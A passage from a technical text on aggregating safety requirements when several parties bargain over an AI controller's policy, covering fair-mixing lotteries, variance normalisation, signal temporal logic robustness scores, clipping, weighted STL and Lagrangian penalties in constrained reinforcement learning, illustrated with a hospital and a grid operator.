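The conflict disappears when there are at most four parties or at most three policies. According to *Fair mixing*, Duddy proved in 2015 that a lottery in such a bargain is efficient as long as it avoids *dominated* policies. A policy is dominated if another policy has all of its approvals and at least one more. The conditional utilitarian rule always avoids dominated policies, so in these bargains it is efficient and strategyproof and guarantees unanimous fair share. For the hospital and the operator, it gives P and Q equal probability, as the Nash rule does.

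Strategyproofness prevents parties from gaining by misreporting only if their preferences really are dichotomous. If R were available and the operator privately used the logarithmic scale, it could claim a limit of 0.0005 and so reject R. The conditional utilitarian rule would then draw Q with probability 1/2 and P and R with probability 1/4 each. The operator's average logarithmic gain would be 2.75, compared with 2 if R were chosen for certain.

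### Rescaling approvals before adding them

The utilitarian rule adds the parties' scores, so unlike the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, it depends on the units used for each party's scores. One way to fix the units is to score every approval as 1. Another is variance normalisation, which rescales each party's scores to have the same variance across the options before they are added.

If a party approves a fraction q of the options, its scores of 0 and 1 have variance q(1 − q). Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap between an approved and a rejected option

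1/√(q(1 − q))

The gap is 2 for a party that approves half the options, and about 10.05 for one that approves a single option out of a hundred. Suppose five hospitals approve the same 50 policies on a list of 100, while the operator approves only one policy, which the hospitals reject. The hospitals' combined weight is 5 × 2 = 10, so the operator narrowly wins. The same approvals give the operator's policy very different probabilities under the different rules:

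| Rule | Probability of the operator's policy |
|---|---|
| Sum of approvals | 0 |
| Nash | 1/6 |
| Egalitarian | 1/2 |
| Sum after variance normalisation | 1 |

The blog post *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* gives an extreme example of this, in which a powerful AI maximises the variance-normalised sum of everyone's utilities. A man called Bob gives the maximum score to exactly one option and the minimum to all others. Ordinary people have many options close to their best and many close to their worst, so Bob outweighs billions of them. In the yes-or-no case, someone who approves one option out of m outweighs about √m/2 people who each approve half. Bob would need about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options to outweigh eight billion people, which is not many if the options are all the ways an AI could rearrange the world.

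The weights also depend on options that nobody wants. Adding 900 policies that everyone rejects to the list of 100 raises the operator's gap to about 31.6 and the hospitals' to about 4.6, so the operator could now outweigh six hospitals. The normalisation gives more weight to any party that approves few options, whether that party is cautious, reckless or lying about what it accepts, which weakens the case for giving the most weight to the party with the strictest requirement.

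### Limits on a lottery and limits on each policy

The fair-mixing rules do not specify what a limit on risk applies to when a coin toss decides between P and Q.

| Option | Hospital's violation probability (limit 0.035) | Operator's violation probability (limit 0.006) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.01, within the limit | 0.01, over the limit |
| Q | 0.05, over the limit | 0.00001, within the limit |
| Even lottery between P and Q | 0.03, within the limit | about 0.005, within the limit |

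The lottery meets both limits, although neither policy does on its own. If the limits apply to the lottery as a whole, both parties approve it and each scores 1. If they apply to whichever policy the parties deploy, each party is satisfied half the time and scores 1/2.

A lottery can also be acceptable under one reading but not the other. Both overall risks are within their limits when the probability of P is between 37.5% and just under 60%. With three hospitals and two operators, the Nash rule for approvals draws P with probability 60%, which puts the operators' overall risk at 0.006004, slightly over their limit.

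Lotteries are hard to exclude on formal grounds. A controller that tosses a coin when first switched on, and then follows P or Q, is itself a policy, and a verifier could certify its overall risks. Control engineers use such controllers deliberately. According to *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2016), random choice can lower the expected cost of meeting limits on risk, and with K limits, drawing one of K + 1 plans at the start is enough. In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023), Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues study a single limit on the probability of ever leaving a safe set during a run. The lowest-cost policy that meets this limit chooses at random between two deterministic policies. They warn that such policies can be "controversial", because when every safe action has a high cost, the optimal policy may recommend actions that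 are likely to violate safety.

The earlier draw between P and R could leave the hospital with a policy over its limit. A draw between P and Q always leaves one of the parties with a policy over its limit. If a limit is a promise about the system people will live with, it should apply to the policy that is drawn. No lottery between P and Q can then keep the promise to both parties, so they need a new policy or have to stay with the fallback.

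Repeating the draw spreads the burden more evenly. Aziz and colleagues let the probabilities represent shares of time, and consider mixing best suited to frequent decisions with low stakes. For rare decisions with high stakes, they describe a single outcome as the traditional ideal. Suppose the violation probabilities are for one year and independent from year to year. The hospital has a 50% chance of spending the whole decade under Q if the parties toss the coin once for ten years, but only about a 0.1% chance if they toss it every January. The expected number of years with an outage is 0.3 either way, although the chance of at least one such year is 24.8% with a single toss and 26.3% with yearly tosses. Certificates for P and Q that assume a fresh start would not cover switching between them each year, so that would need its own proof.

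Approvals also don't show how badly a policy fails. Q halves the hospital's risk compared with the fallback, from 0.1 to 0.05, but the hospital scores both at 0. A policy that was certain to cut off the hospital's power and matched Q for the operator would get the same approvals as Q, so every rule in this section would treat the two alike. Replacing Q with that policy in an even lottery with P would raise the hospital's overall risk from 0.03 to 0.505.

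## Margins of satisfaction as scores

Approvals show whether a policy passes, but not by how much. Engineers who test cars, drones and other physical systems often measure the distance to the limit instead. They write a requirement in *signal temporal logic* (STL), which applies the operators of temporal logic to measured quantities such as speed or load, and calculate a *robustness score* for each trajectory. A positive score means the trajectory meets the requirement, a negative score means it doesn't, and the size of the score is the margin. Using this score directly as a utility can cause problems, because it can depend on the units inside the formula, and averaging it over trajectories can make an unsafe policy look better than a safe one.

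### From a formula to a margin

The basic statements of STL are inequalities of the form f(x) ≥ 0, where x is the state of the system. "The load is at most 100 megawatts (MW)" becomes 100 − load ≥ 0, and the left side is the margin. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, extended such margins to whole formulas, and Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, restated the definition for STL. The score ρ of a formula at time t comes from the scores of its parts:

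- Inequality: ρ(f(x) ≥ 0, t) = f(x(t))
- Not: ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- And: ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) = the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t)
- Always: ρ(G[a,b] φ, t) = the smallest value of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b
- Eventually: ρ(F[a,b] φ, t) = the largest value of ρ(φ, t′) over the same period

"Or" takes the larger of two scores. "Always" works like a long chain of "and", and "eventually" like a long chain of "or".

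Suppose the operator requires that the load on a line never exceed 100 MW during the next four hours, and that it fall to 80 MW or less at some point in that time. One trajectory, with hourly readings, is:

| Hour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load (MW) | 82 | 91 | 97 | 88 | 74 |
| 100 − load | 18 | 9 | **3** | 12 | 26 |
| 80 − load | −2 | −11 | −17 | −8 | **6** |

The "always" part scores 3, the smallest number in its row, and the "eventually" part scores 6, the largest in its row. The whole requirement scores 3, the smaller of the two.

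Fainekos and Pappas prove that the score is *sound*, meaning that the requirement holds if the score is positive and fails if it is negative. If the score is zero, the requirement may hold or fail. They also prove that the size of the score is a tolerance. Any trajectory whose load differs from this one's by less than 3 MW at every reading also meets the requirement. According to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), this version, with its minimum and maximum, is still the one engineers use most in testing and monitoring.

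The score can understate how much a signal can change without violating the requirement. In one of Fainekos and Pappas's examples, a signal must at every moment lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1, and it stays at 0. It could move by almost 2 in either direction and still meet the requirement, but its margin within each range is only 1, so the score is 1. If an engineer wrote the same requirement as "always between −2 and 2", the score would be 2. Two formulas that are true of the same trajectories can therefore give a party different utilities.

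The score also does not reflect timing. In the example, the load falls below 80 MW only at the last reading. If the same load curve began an hour later, the load at hour 4 would be 88 MW and the requirement would fail, despite the original margin of 6 MW. Donzé and Maler therefore define a separate *time robustness*, which measures how much earlier or later events could happen without changing the verdict. A party that cares about both kinds of margin needs a way to combine megawatts with hours.

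### Units inside a formula

Combining quantities is a problem even without timing. Suppose a city wants a delivery robot to stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians and below 10 km/h. One policy drives slowly and the other keeps a wide distance:

| Policy | Distance margin | Speed margin | Score with distance in metres | Score with distance in centimetres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.5 m | 3 km/h | 0.5 | **3** |
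| Wide | 0.8 m | 0.6 km/h | **0.6** | 0.6 |

The city appears to prefer the wide policy if its engineers measure distance in metres, and the slow policy if they use centimetres. If the delivery company gains equally from both policies, and both parties find them better than the fallback, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules select the policy with the higher city score, so the choice of unit also changes which policy they select.

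The outcome under both rules doesn't depend on the unit of a party's score, but it can still depend on the units of the margins. Changing metres to centimetres multiplies only one of the two margins by 100 before the formula takes the minimum. The city's scores change from 0.5 and 0.6 to 3 and 0.6, which reverses their order. Changing only the zero and unit of the score would have kept the order the same.

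Engineers call this the scale problem. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) gives the example of a car that must exceed 20 km/h whenever its engine runs above 4,000 revolutions per minute. The engine margin can be in the thousands while the speed margin is in the tens, so one can completely hide the other. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour makes the mismatch worse, and replacing the maximum and minimum with sums and products doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues were searching for inputs that make a system fail, so their algorithm could concentrate on one part of the formula at a time, but a bargaining rule needs a single score from each party.

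The usual remedy is to remove the units. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) notes that a score from mixed quantities has no direct physical meaning, and suggests dividing each quantity by its known operating range. But the choice of range can change which policy wins. If the engineers divide speeds by 10 km/h and distances by 1 metre, the slow policy wins 0.3 to 0.06. If they divide distances by 10 metres instead, the wide policy wins 0.06 to 0.05. Using a single range for the whole formula is no better. In an example from *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023), a speed margin of 45 out of a possible 50 shrinks to about 0.02, because the formula also contains engine speed, whose margin can reach 2,100.

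Even a formula with only one quantity can be scored in different ways. "Load ≤ 100" and "load² ≤ 10,000" are true of the same non-negative loads, but their margins at 97 MW are 3 and 591, and squaring also changes the relative sizes of the margins at different loads. Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues stress in *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (2013) that the function inside each inequality is part of the requirement, since a different function gives a different score. A party can therefore change the shape of its scale by choosing how to write the formula, without changing which trajectories pass.

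### Averages can hide failures

Expected utility averages a policy's scores over its trajectories. Suppose a risky policy has a margin of +10 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise, while a steady policy always has a margin of +1.

| Policy | Mean margin | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = **8.9** | 0.9 |
| Steady | 1 | **1** |

The policy that fails one time in ten has a much higher mean score. Soundness doesn't prevent this, because it applies to each trajectory separately, and large margins on good trajectories can outweigh failures on bad ones in the mean.

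A standard gamble shows how strange these preferences are. If the margin is a party's utility, the party should be indifferent between a certain margin of 1 and a gamble with a 2/11 chance of +10 and a 9/11 chance of −1. It would accept an 82% chance of breaking its requirement for an 18% chance of a large margin. Some parties might accept this for a mild limit on noise, but they would hardly accept it for a limit on power cuts in a hospital.

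Bartocci and colleagues split the mean into three numbers. If s is the satisfaction probability and no trajectory scores exactly zero,

mean margin = s × (mean margin when the requirement holds) + (1 − s) × (mean margin when it fails)

In one simulated chemical system, the number of molecules settles at either a high or a low level. The requirement was that the number rise to at least 300 and stay there for a set time. It held in 45.5% of runs, with a mean margin of about 170 when it held and −240 when it failed. The overall mean was −53. A system that hovered around 300 could have the same satisfaction probability but quite different margins, so the margins add information. But the overall mean combines how often the system fails with how badly, and a party may care about these in very different proportions. Risk measures, covered in a later section, can give more weight to the worst runs.

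Averaging the trajectories before scoring them would be worse. Suppose the limit is 100 MW, and the load is 80 MW in half of all runs and 110 MW in the other half. The average load of 95 MW has a margin of 5 MW, although half the runs break the limit.

### What a cap changes

Margins may also have no upper or lower limit. Chalupa and colleagues give the example of a signal that must settle within 0.5 of some constant level. Its score is at most 0.5 but can be arbitrarily negative. Fainekos and Pappas assign a score of plus infinity to a statement that is always true. To keep extreme scores from dominating a bargain, the parties could *clip* them, replacing any score above a cap with the cap and any score below a floor with the floor.

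The cap can decide which policy wins. Suppose the hospital and the operator compare P, Q and R on one reference storm, so no averaging is needed. The hospital's margin is its spare supply and the operator's is the spare capacity on its lines, both in megawatts. The fallback just reaches both limits, so it scores zero for both parties, and each party's margin under a policy equals its gain over the fallback.

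| Cap | P: margins and product | R: margins and product | Q: margins and product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 6 → 48 | 5, 12 → 60 | 3, 40 → **120** |
| 10 MW | 8, 6 → 48 | 5, 10 → **50** | 3, 10 → 30 |
| 7 MW | 7, 6 → **42** | 5, 7 → 35 | 3, 7 → 21 |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both select Q without a cap, R with a cap of 10 MW and P with a cap of 7 MW. Each cap assumes that spare capacity beyond it is worth nothing, which here removes most of the operator's reason to prefer Q. A floor matters when the fallback is far below a limit, because it determines how much a party gains from any agreement.

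Clipping also helps with averages. With a floor of −1 and a cap of +1, the risky policy's mean falls to 0.8 and the steady policy's stays at 1, so the steady policy scores higher. If the parties move the floor and cap toward zero and rescale the result to run from −1 to 1, only the sign of each margin remains in the limit. The mean is then 2s − 1, which is the satisfaction probability s, shifted and rescaled. By choosing the floor and cap, the parties therefore decide how much the size of a margin counts beyond its sign.

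### Smooth and averaged scores

The minimum is awkward for learning algorithms, because improving any part of a requirement other than the worst one leaves the score unchanged. Researchers have proposed many replacements. One common substitute for the minimum of several margins is

−(1/β) × log(Σ exp(−β × margin))

which approaches the true minimum as β grows. For the "always" part of the load example, whose true score is 3, it gives 2.997 when β is 1. If the engineers keep β at 1 but measure the load in tens of megawatts, the result is −0.52. The score is now negative even though the load never exceeds its limit, so this formula is not sound, and here units matter even with a single quantity.

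*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) instead averages the margins. When they are all positive, it adds 1 to each, takes their geometric mean and subtracts 1. The "always" part then scores 11.2, because the large margins at other hours offset the small one at hour 2. The sign is still correct, but the score is no longer a tolerance, since a rise of 3.1 MW at hour 2 would break the limit.

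Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, set out six criteria for the function that combines the margins of an "and":

- Soundness: the sign of the score matches the truth of the formula.
- Idempotence and commutativity: equal margins give that same margin as the score, and the order of the parts is irrelevant.
- Weak smoothness: the score has no jumps, and its slope changes abruptly only where two parts tie for the smallest margin.
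- Shadow-lifting: when all margins are equal, improving any one of them raises the score.
- Boundedness: the score lies between the smallest and the largest margin.
- Scale-invariance: multiplying all margins by the same factor multiplies the score by that factor.

The minimum fails the shadow-lifting test, and the arithmetic-geometric mean fails weak smoothness and scale-invariance. Scale-invariance would not have helped with the city's robot, because it applies only when all the margins are multiplied by the same factor.

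A sound and idempotent score cannot be smooth everywhere. If one margin is zero, the score must be zero however large the other margin is, because it changes sign there. So, starting from the point where both margins are zero, raising either one alone leaves the score at zero. If the score were smooth at that point, it would also be flat initially when both margins rise together, but idempotence requires it to rise at the same rate as they do.

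Varnai and Dimarogonas construct a score that meets all six criteria, but they show that any such score must sometimes fall when a margin improves. With the setting from their simulations, two broken parts with margins of −1 and −0.8 score about −0.94. Repairing the second part, which raises its margin to +1, lowers the score to about −1.00. A bargaining rule that used this score as a utility would treat a party as worse off after one of its two violations was fixed.

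The new score did fairly well as a training signal. In a simulated task in which a robot had to keep returning to two regions, training with it reached satisfaction 20–25% faster than training with the minimum. Over 25 runs without guidance for the robot's exploration, however, the new score led to a feasible solution in 60% of cases, compared with 84% for the minimum and 48% for the arithmetic-geometric mean. With weak guidance, the rate was 100% for both the new score and the minimum, and 28% for the arithmetic-geometric mean. These results concern how quickly an algorithm finds a good trajectory, so they are no reason to think that differences in the score match a party's preferences.

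### Weights, and learning them from preferences

Weighted STL lets a party state which parts of a requirement matter most. In *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020) attach a positive weight to each part of a formula and to each moment in time. The weights change the size of the score but never its sign, so a trajectory that breaks the requirement cannot score higher than one that meets it.

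Weights are most useful when a system cannot meet every part of a requirement. In Mehdipour and colleagues' example, a car must reach its destination within seven steps, stay in its lane and avoid a blocked area, but the blocked area lies across its lane. The weights determine whether leaving the lane or entering the blocked area counts as the smaller violation. *A Signal Temporal Logic Approach for Task-Based Coordination of Multi-Aerial Systems* (Silano, Caballero and colleagues, 2025) uses weights in the same way to settle conflicts between tasks when drones inspect wind turbines.

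In the robot example, switching from metres to centimetres had the same effect as giving distance a weight of 100. With explicit weights, the city can at least see what it is choosing, though the weights' meaning depends on the formula. Mehdipour and colleagues multiply a satisfied part's margin by one minus its share of the total weight, and a violated part's margin by the share itself, so that an important part is more likely to determine the minimum. If two parts have weights of 4 and 2 and equal margins, the part with weight 4 determines the score, which is 0.083 when both margins are 0.25 and −0.167 when both are −0.25.

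Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, multiply each margin by its weight. A high weight makes a violation worse, but it also enlarges the margin of a satisfied part, so that part is less likely to determine the minimum. Copying weights from one system to the other could reverse their effect.

Karagulle and colleagues learn the weights from comparisons such as "trajectory A is better than trajectory B". They search for the weights that order as many pairs as possible correctly. They first remove the parts of the formula that cannot affect a trajectory's score, then take logarithms so that products of weights and margins become sums, which standard optimisation software can handle.

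In their first test, a simulated robot had to visit one of two regions, continue to a third and avoid an unsafe area. The researchers generated five pairs of trajectories and three sets of preferences: an original set, a copy with one answer reversed and a copy with all answers reversed. The weights learned from each set produced a visibly different route.

The second test used Formula 1 races at Monza. The formula described five parts of a good race: starting position, lap times, pit stops, the gap to the car in front and laps completed. The program learned weights from the final rankings in 2021, 2022 and 2024, and the researchers tested those weights on the 2025 race. They compared the results with the best of 10,000 random sets of weights, averaged over 1,000 repetitions. The table shows the percentage of pairs of cars ranked in the right order.

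| Formula and cars | Random weights: training | Random weights: 2025 | Learned weights: training | Learned weights: 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five parts, finishers only | 86.7 | **82.5** | **92.9** | 81.7 |
| All five parts, all cars | 81.2 | 78.8 | **85.3** | **85.3** |
| Without lap times, finishers only | 86.7 | **82.5** | **93.9** | 81.7 |
| Without lap times, all cars | 81.3 | **78.9** | **90.2** | 64.7 |

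The learned weights fitted the old races better in all four cases, but the new race in only one. The program overfitted badly without lap times and with all cars included. The experiment tested only one new race, and a race result is not a person's preference, so it mainly shows that weighted formulas can reproduce a complicated ranking.

Comparisons like these determine only a ranking. If the program learned the hospital's score from them, the cube of that score would fit the answers equally well, so bargaining would still require standard gambles to set the scale. Averaging the scores also removes the protection against unsafe trajectories, as the example of the risky policy showed.

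### When a margin is evidence of safety

A margin is evidence of safety when someone can bound how far the real trajectory will depart from the modelled one. Fainekos and Pappas show that if every real trajectory stays within δ of the modelled one, and the margin is larger than δ, then every real trajectory meets the requirement. The 3 MW margin in the first example is therefore enough if the real load stays within 2 MW of the modelled load, but not if the error can reach 5 MW. A margin computed from hourly readings needs a similar bound, because the load might exceed 100 MW between two readings. Fainekos and Pappas therefore also derive conditions on how quickly a signal can change between samples.

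With a firm bound on the error, a margin beyond δ brings no further safety, and the requirement becomes pass-or-fail again with a stricter limit. If the error is random instead, let D be its largest size over the whole trajectory. A policy with a positive margin ρ then meets the requirement with probability at least

Pr(D < ρ)

This number can serve as a cautious utility. It has no units and cannot exceed 1, and it has the same form as Castagnoli and Li Calzi's random targets. It also lets the cap be interpreted as the largest value D can take. If D is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10 MW for both parties in the reference storm, each party's score rises in proportion to its margin up to 10 MW and then stays constant, and the Nash rule selects R. If D ranges only up to 7 MW, the rule selects P. Evidence about the world model's accuracy can therefore determine the cap, which the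 parties would otherwise have to choose.

If the world model already includes these errors, the satisfaction probability accounts for them, so rewarding wide margins counts them twice. A party may still value a wide margin for other reasons, such as slower wear on lines that run well below their limit, but it would do better to write those reasons into its requirement.

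## Penalty weights and Lagrange multipliers

A party usually wants more from an AI system than that its requirement holds. A common way to combine the two is to subtract a penalty for risk:

utility = benefit − w × violation probability

The weight w is the benefit that the party would give up to avoid a violation that would otherwise be certain. The penalised objective is an ordinary expected utility that subtracts w for each violation, so a bargaining rule can use it. But somebody has to supply w. One candidate is the Lagrange multiplier, which comes from solving an optimisation problem with a limit on risk and has the same units as w.

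Suppose the hospital and the operator are considering an optional service in which an AI moves some of the hospital's power use, such as laundry and cooling, to cheaper hours. The hospital requires that the AI never cause an outage. If they don't agree, nothing changes, so the fallback adds no risk and scores zero for both.

| Policy | Hospital's benefit (£ million a year) | Violation probability | Operator's gain |
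|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.3 |
| T | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.6 |

### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

A *constrained Markov decision process* is an MDP with several reward functions. The policy must maximise the expected total of one of them while the others reach set thresholds. A reward of −1 at the end of each run that breaks the requirement has an expected total of −p, so a threshold on it limits the violation probability. With b(π) as the benefit of policy π and δ as the limit, the hospital's problem is:

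maximise b(π), subject to p(π) ≤ δ

Let the risk limit δ be 0.0004. S is within the limit and T is not. If the limit applies to the overall risk of a lottery, the best choice is to draw T with probability 1/3 and S otherwise. The overall risk is then exactly 0.0004 and the average benefit is 0.433.

*Lagrangian relaxation* replaces the limit with a charge. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = b(π) − λ × [p(π) − δ]

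where the multiplier λ is zero or more. Let d(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy achieves for a given λ. A policy within the limit pays no net charge, so its L is at least its benefit. Therefore d(λ) can never be lower than the best benefit within the limit, and the *dual problem* is to find the λ that makes this upper bound as low as possible.

In the example, T has the highest L when λ is small, and d(λ) = 0.9 − 0.0006λ. S has the highest L when λ is larger, and d(λ) = 0.2 + 0.0003λ. The two lines cross at λ = 0.7/0.0009, or about 778, where d(λ) reaches its minimum of 0.433. This lowest upper bound equals the best benefit within the limit, so there is no *duality gap*.

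The multiplier is the rate at which the maximum average benefit rises as the limit δ increases, for small changes in δ. If the hospital raised δ from 0.0004 to 0.0005, it could draw T with probability 4/9 instead of 1/3. The average benefit would rise by about 0.078, which is 778 times the change in δ.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero if the rewards are bounded, some policy meets every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition), and all randomised policies are allowed. Mixing two policies averages their rewards and risks, so the best achievable value is a concave function of the constraint limits, and strong duality follows. For neural networks, the gap can be made arbitrarily small if the network can imitate any policy closely enough.

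If the parties refuse to randomise between S and T, the best benefit within the limit falls to 0.2, but the lowest upper bound stays at 0.433.

### Finding the multiplier step by step

Engineers rarely know the right multiplier in advance, so they adjust it during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Lagrangian relaxation as often the most practical way to train constrained policies. In each round, the algorithm improves the policy for the current λ, measures its risk, and updates

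λ ← max{0, λ + η × [p(π) − δ]}

where η is a step size. Risk above the limit raises the price, and risk below the limit lowers it. With η at one million, and a full search for the best policy in each round, the example runs as follows:

| Round | λ | Best policy | Risk minus limit | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | T | +0.0006 | 600 |
| 2 | 600 | T | +0.0006 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 | S | −0.0003 | 900 |
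| 4 | 900 | S | −0.0003 | 600 |
| 5 | 600 | T | +0.0006 | 1,200 |

From round 2, the pattern T, S, S repeats forever. Averaged over the cycle, the risk is 0.0004 and the benefit is 0.433, the same as in the best lottery. But no single round produces that lottery. An engineer who stops after round 5 deploys T, which has 2.5 times the permitted risk. A smaller step size shrinks the swings in λ but doesn't end the alternation.

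Knowing the correct multiplier, λ = 7000/9, doesn't help either, because it gives S, T and every lottery between them the same L. A search for the best penalised policy may therefore return any of them. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) traces the problem to the fact that an MDP with a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas a constrained MDP may need a random one. It compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy has the same expected winnings against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play is safe if the opponent can then adapt.

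*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three places. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of places 1 and 2, and as much as possible of the rest in place 0. From place 0 it has to move to 1 or 2, and from either of those it can stay or return to 0. Choosing between the available moves with a coin toss solves the problem. Suppose the requirements are replaced with weights, so that the robot earns 1 per step in place 0, λ₁ per step in place 1 and λ₂ per step in place 2. If both weights are below 1, the best policy spends half its time in place 0, which leaves too little time for the other two. If the larger weight is above 1, the best policy stays in that place forever. If both equal 1, all policies are equally good. No choice of weights singles out a policy that meets the requirements, even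 though the duality gap is zero.

Their remedy is to keep updating the multipliers after deployment and let the robot switch policies accordingly. They prove that the robot's time averages then meet the requirements with probability one. For a safety case, the verifier would have to certify the whole switching system, and a guarantee about long-run averages does not rule out a catastrophic first violation.

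Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that the oscillation causes violations during training. They damped it by making the multiplier respond to the violation's current size and rate of change, as well as its accumulated total.

### A penalty weight in a bargain

Now let the hospital bring the penalised utility to the bargain with the operator. Its gains are 0.2 − 0.0001w from S and 0.9 − 0.001w from T. It prefers T if

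0.9 − 0.001w > 0.2 − 0.0001w, so w < 778

The Nash rule also counts the operator's gain, which is twice as large under T. It selects T if

0.6 × (0.9 − 0.001w) > 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.0001w), so w < 842

T becomes worse than the fallback for the hospital at w = 900, and S does at w = 2,000.

| Weight w | Hospital's favourite | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Below 778 | T | T |
| 778 to 842 | S | T |
| 842 to 2,000 | S | S |
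| Above 2,000 | Fallback | No agreement |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule switches at the same weights as the Nash solution. There are only two policies and the parties rank them in opposite orders, so both rules compare the hospital's proportional loss from T with the operator's proportional loss from S. If lotteries between the two policies were allowed, the Nash solution would be T up to a weight of about 821, and the probability of T would then fall gradually to zero at 900.

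A small error in w can therefore change the outcome substantially. Raising w from 840 to 845 lowers the accepted risk from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand.

The hospital may also misstate w on purpose. Suppose its true weight is 800, so that S is worth 0.12 to it and T is worth 0.10. If it reports 800, the rule selects T. If it claims any weight between 842 and 2,000, it gets S, which is worth 0.02 more to it than T, while the operator's gain halves. If it claims 2,500, the talks fail and it loses the 0.10 it would have received by being honest.

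Overstating w can also backfire without ending the talks. A hospital whose true weight is 500 values S at 0.15 and T at 0.40, so it loses 0.25 if it claims a weight of 1,000 and gets S instead of T. In this example, exaggeration helps the hospital only if its true weight is between 778 and 842, because outside that range the Nash rule picks its favourite policy even when it reports truthfully. With more policies, there would be more compromises that the hospital could shift in its favour. Unlike a party that only bends its scale, a party that misstates w can also change how it appears to rank the policies.

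### Very large weights

A party that regards safety as paramount might want to set w at a billion. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules ignore units, so one can divide the hospital's gain by w without changing the outcome. With b_f and p_f as the fallback's benefit and risk, the result is

(b − b_f)/w + (p_f − p)

As w grows, the first term approaches zero. In the limit, the benefit no longer counts and the hospital's gain is the reduction in risk, as in the satisfaction-probability encoding.

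The fallback here has no risk, so neither S nor T can reduce it, and the hospital refuses both. The result changes if the fallback is risky. If the hospital's existing timers already cause an outage with probability 0.01, S reduces the risk by 0.0099 and T by 0.009.

| Policy | Hospital's gain for very large w | Operator's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.0099 | 0.3 | 0.00297 |
| T | 0.0090 | 0.6 | **0.00540** |

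With this fallback, both rules select T for every value of w. The hospital gets the policy with ten times the risk, even though it cares about almost nothing but safety. T still removes 90% of the fallback's risk, and the operator gains twice as much from T as from the other policy. A large w puts safety above savings in the hospital's own utility, but it doesn't give the hospital priority over the operator.

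People who ask for an enormous weight often have in mind *lexicographic priority*, the rule behind the Safety First axiom, under which benefit only breaks ties. A finite weight can reproduce the lexicographic ranking of a finite list of options. With the riskless fallback, any w above 2,000 ranks the fallback first, S second and T third. But the limit of the utility as the weight grows is −p, which leaves out benefit and so can't break ties. If a policy V had the same risk as S and a benefit of 0.9, a lexicographic party would prefer V to S, but a party with utility −p would be indifferent.

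The two also differ over lotteries. Suppose the alternative to S is a lottery that gives T with a tiny probability and V otherwise. The lottery is slightly riskier than S, and its benefit is higher by 0.7. A lexicographic party always chooses S. A party with a weight of one million chooses the lottery whenever the probability of T is below about 0.08%. A higher weight lowers that threshold but never to zero.

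Some methods set the penalty to infinity. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a method by Sootla and colleagues that assigns a reward of minus infinity after a violation, to train policies that satisfy the constraint with probability one. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) shows that an infinite penalty on violating trajectories allows only policies that never produce one, while a large enough finite penalty keeps expected cost within a limit. In a bargain, S and T would both score minus infinity, since each has some risk. If the fallback had some risk too, every gain would be minus infinity minus minus infinity, which is undefined.

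### Constraints or fixed penalties?

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that deep learning engineers usually shouldn't use fixed penalty weights for requirements that are not negotiable.

They first argue that there may be no weight that gives the right answer. Suppose we minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, with ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x, which is concave over this range, so its minimum is always at one of the ends. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the constraint. If c is above 1, it is at 0, which is stricter than necessary. Adjusting the multiplier during training, with enough damping, found the right solution at every constraint level they tested.

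The second argument is that a fixed weight can take many training runs to tune. In one experiment, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 came that close. The multiplier method had 84% accuracy at the target, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to it. They concede that a finer search might well have found a suitable weight, but each attempt takes a full training run.

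Their third argument, which matters most for a bargain, is about accountability. "At most 0.0004" is a claim anyone can check, and relaxing it is a visible decision. Lowering a weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can be mistaken for routine tuning.

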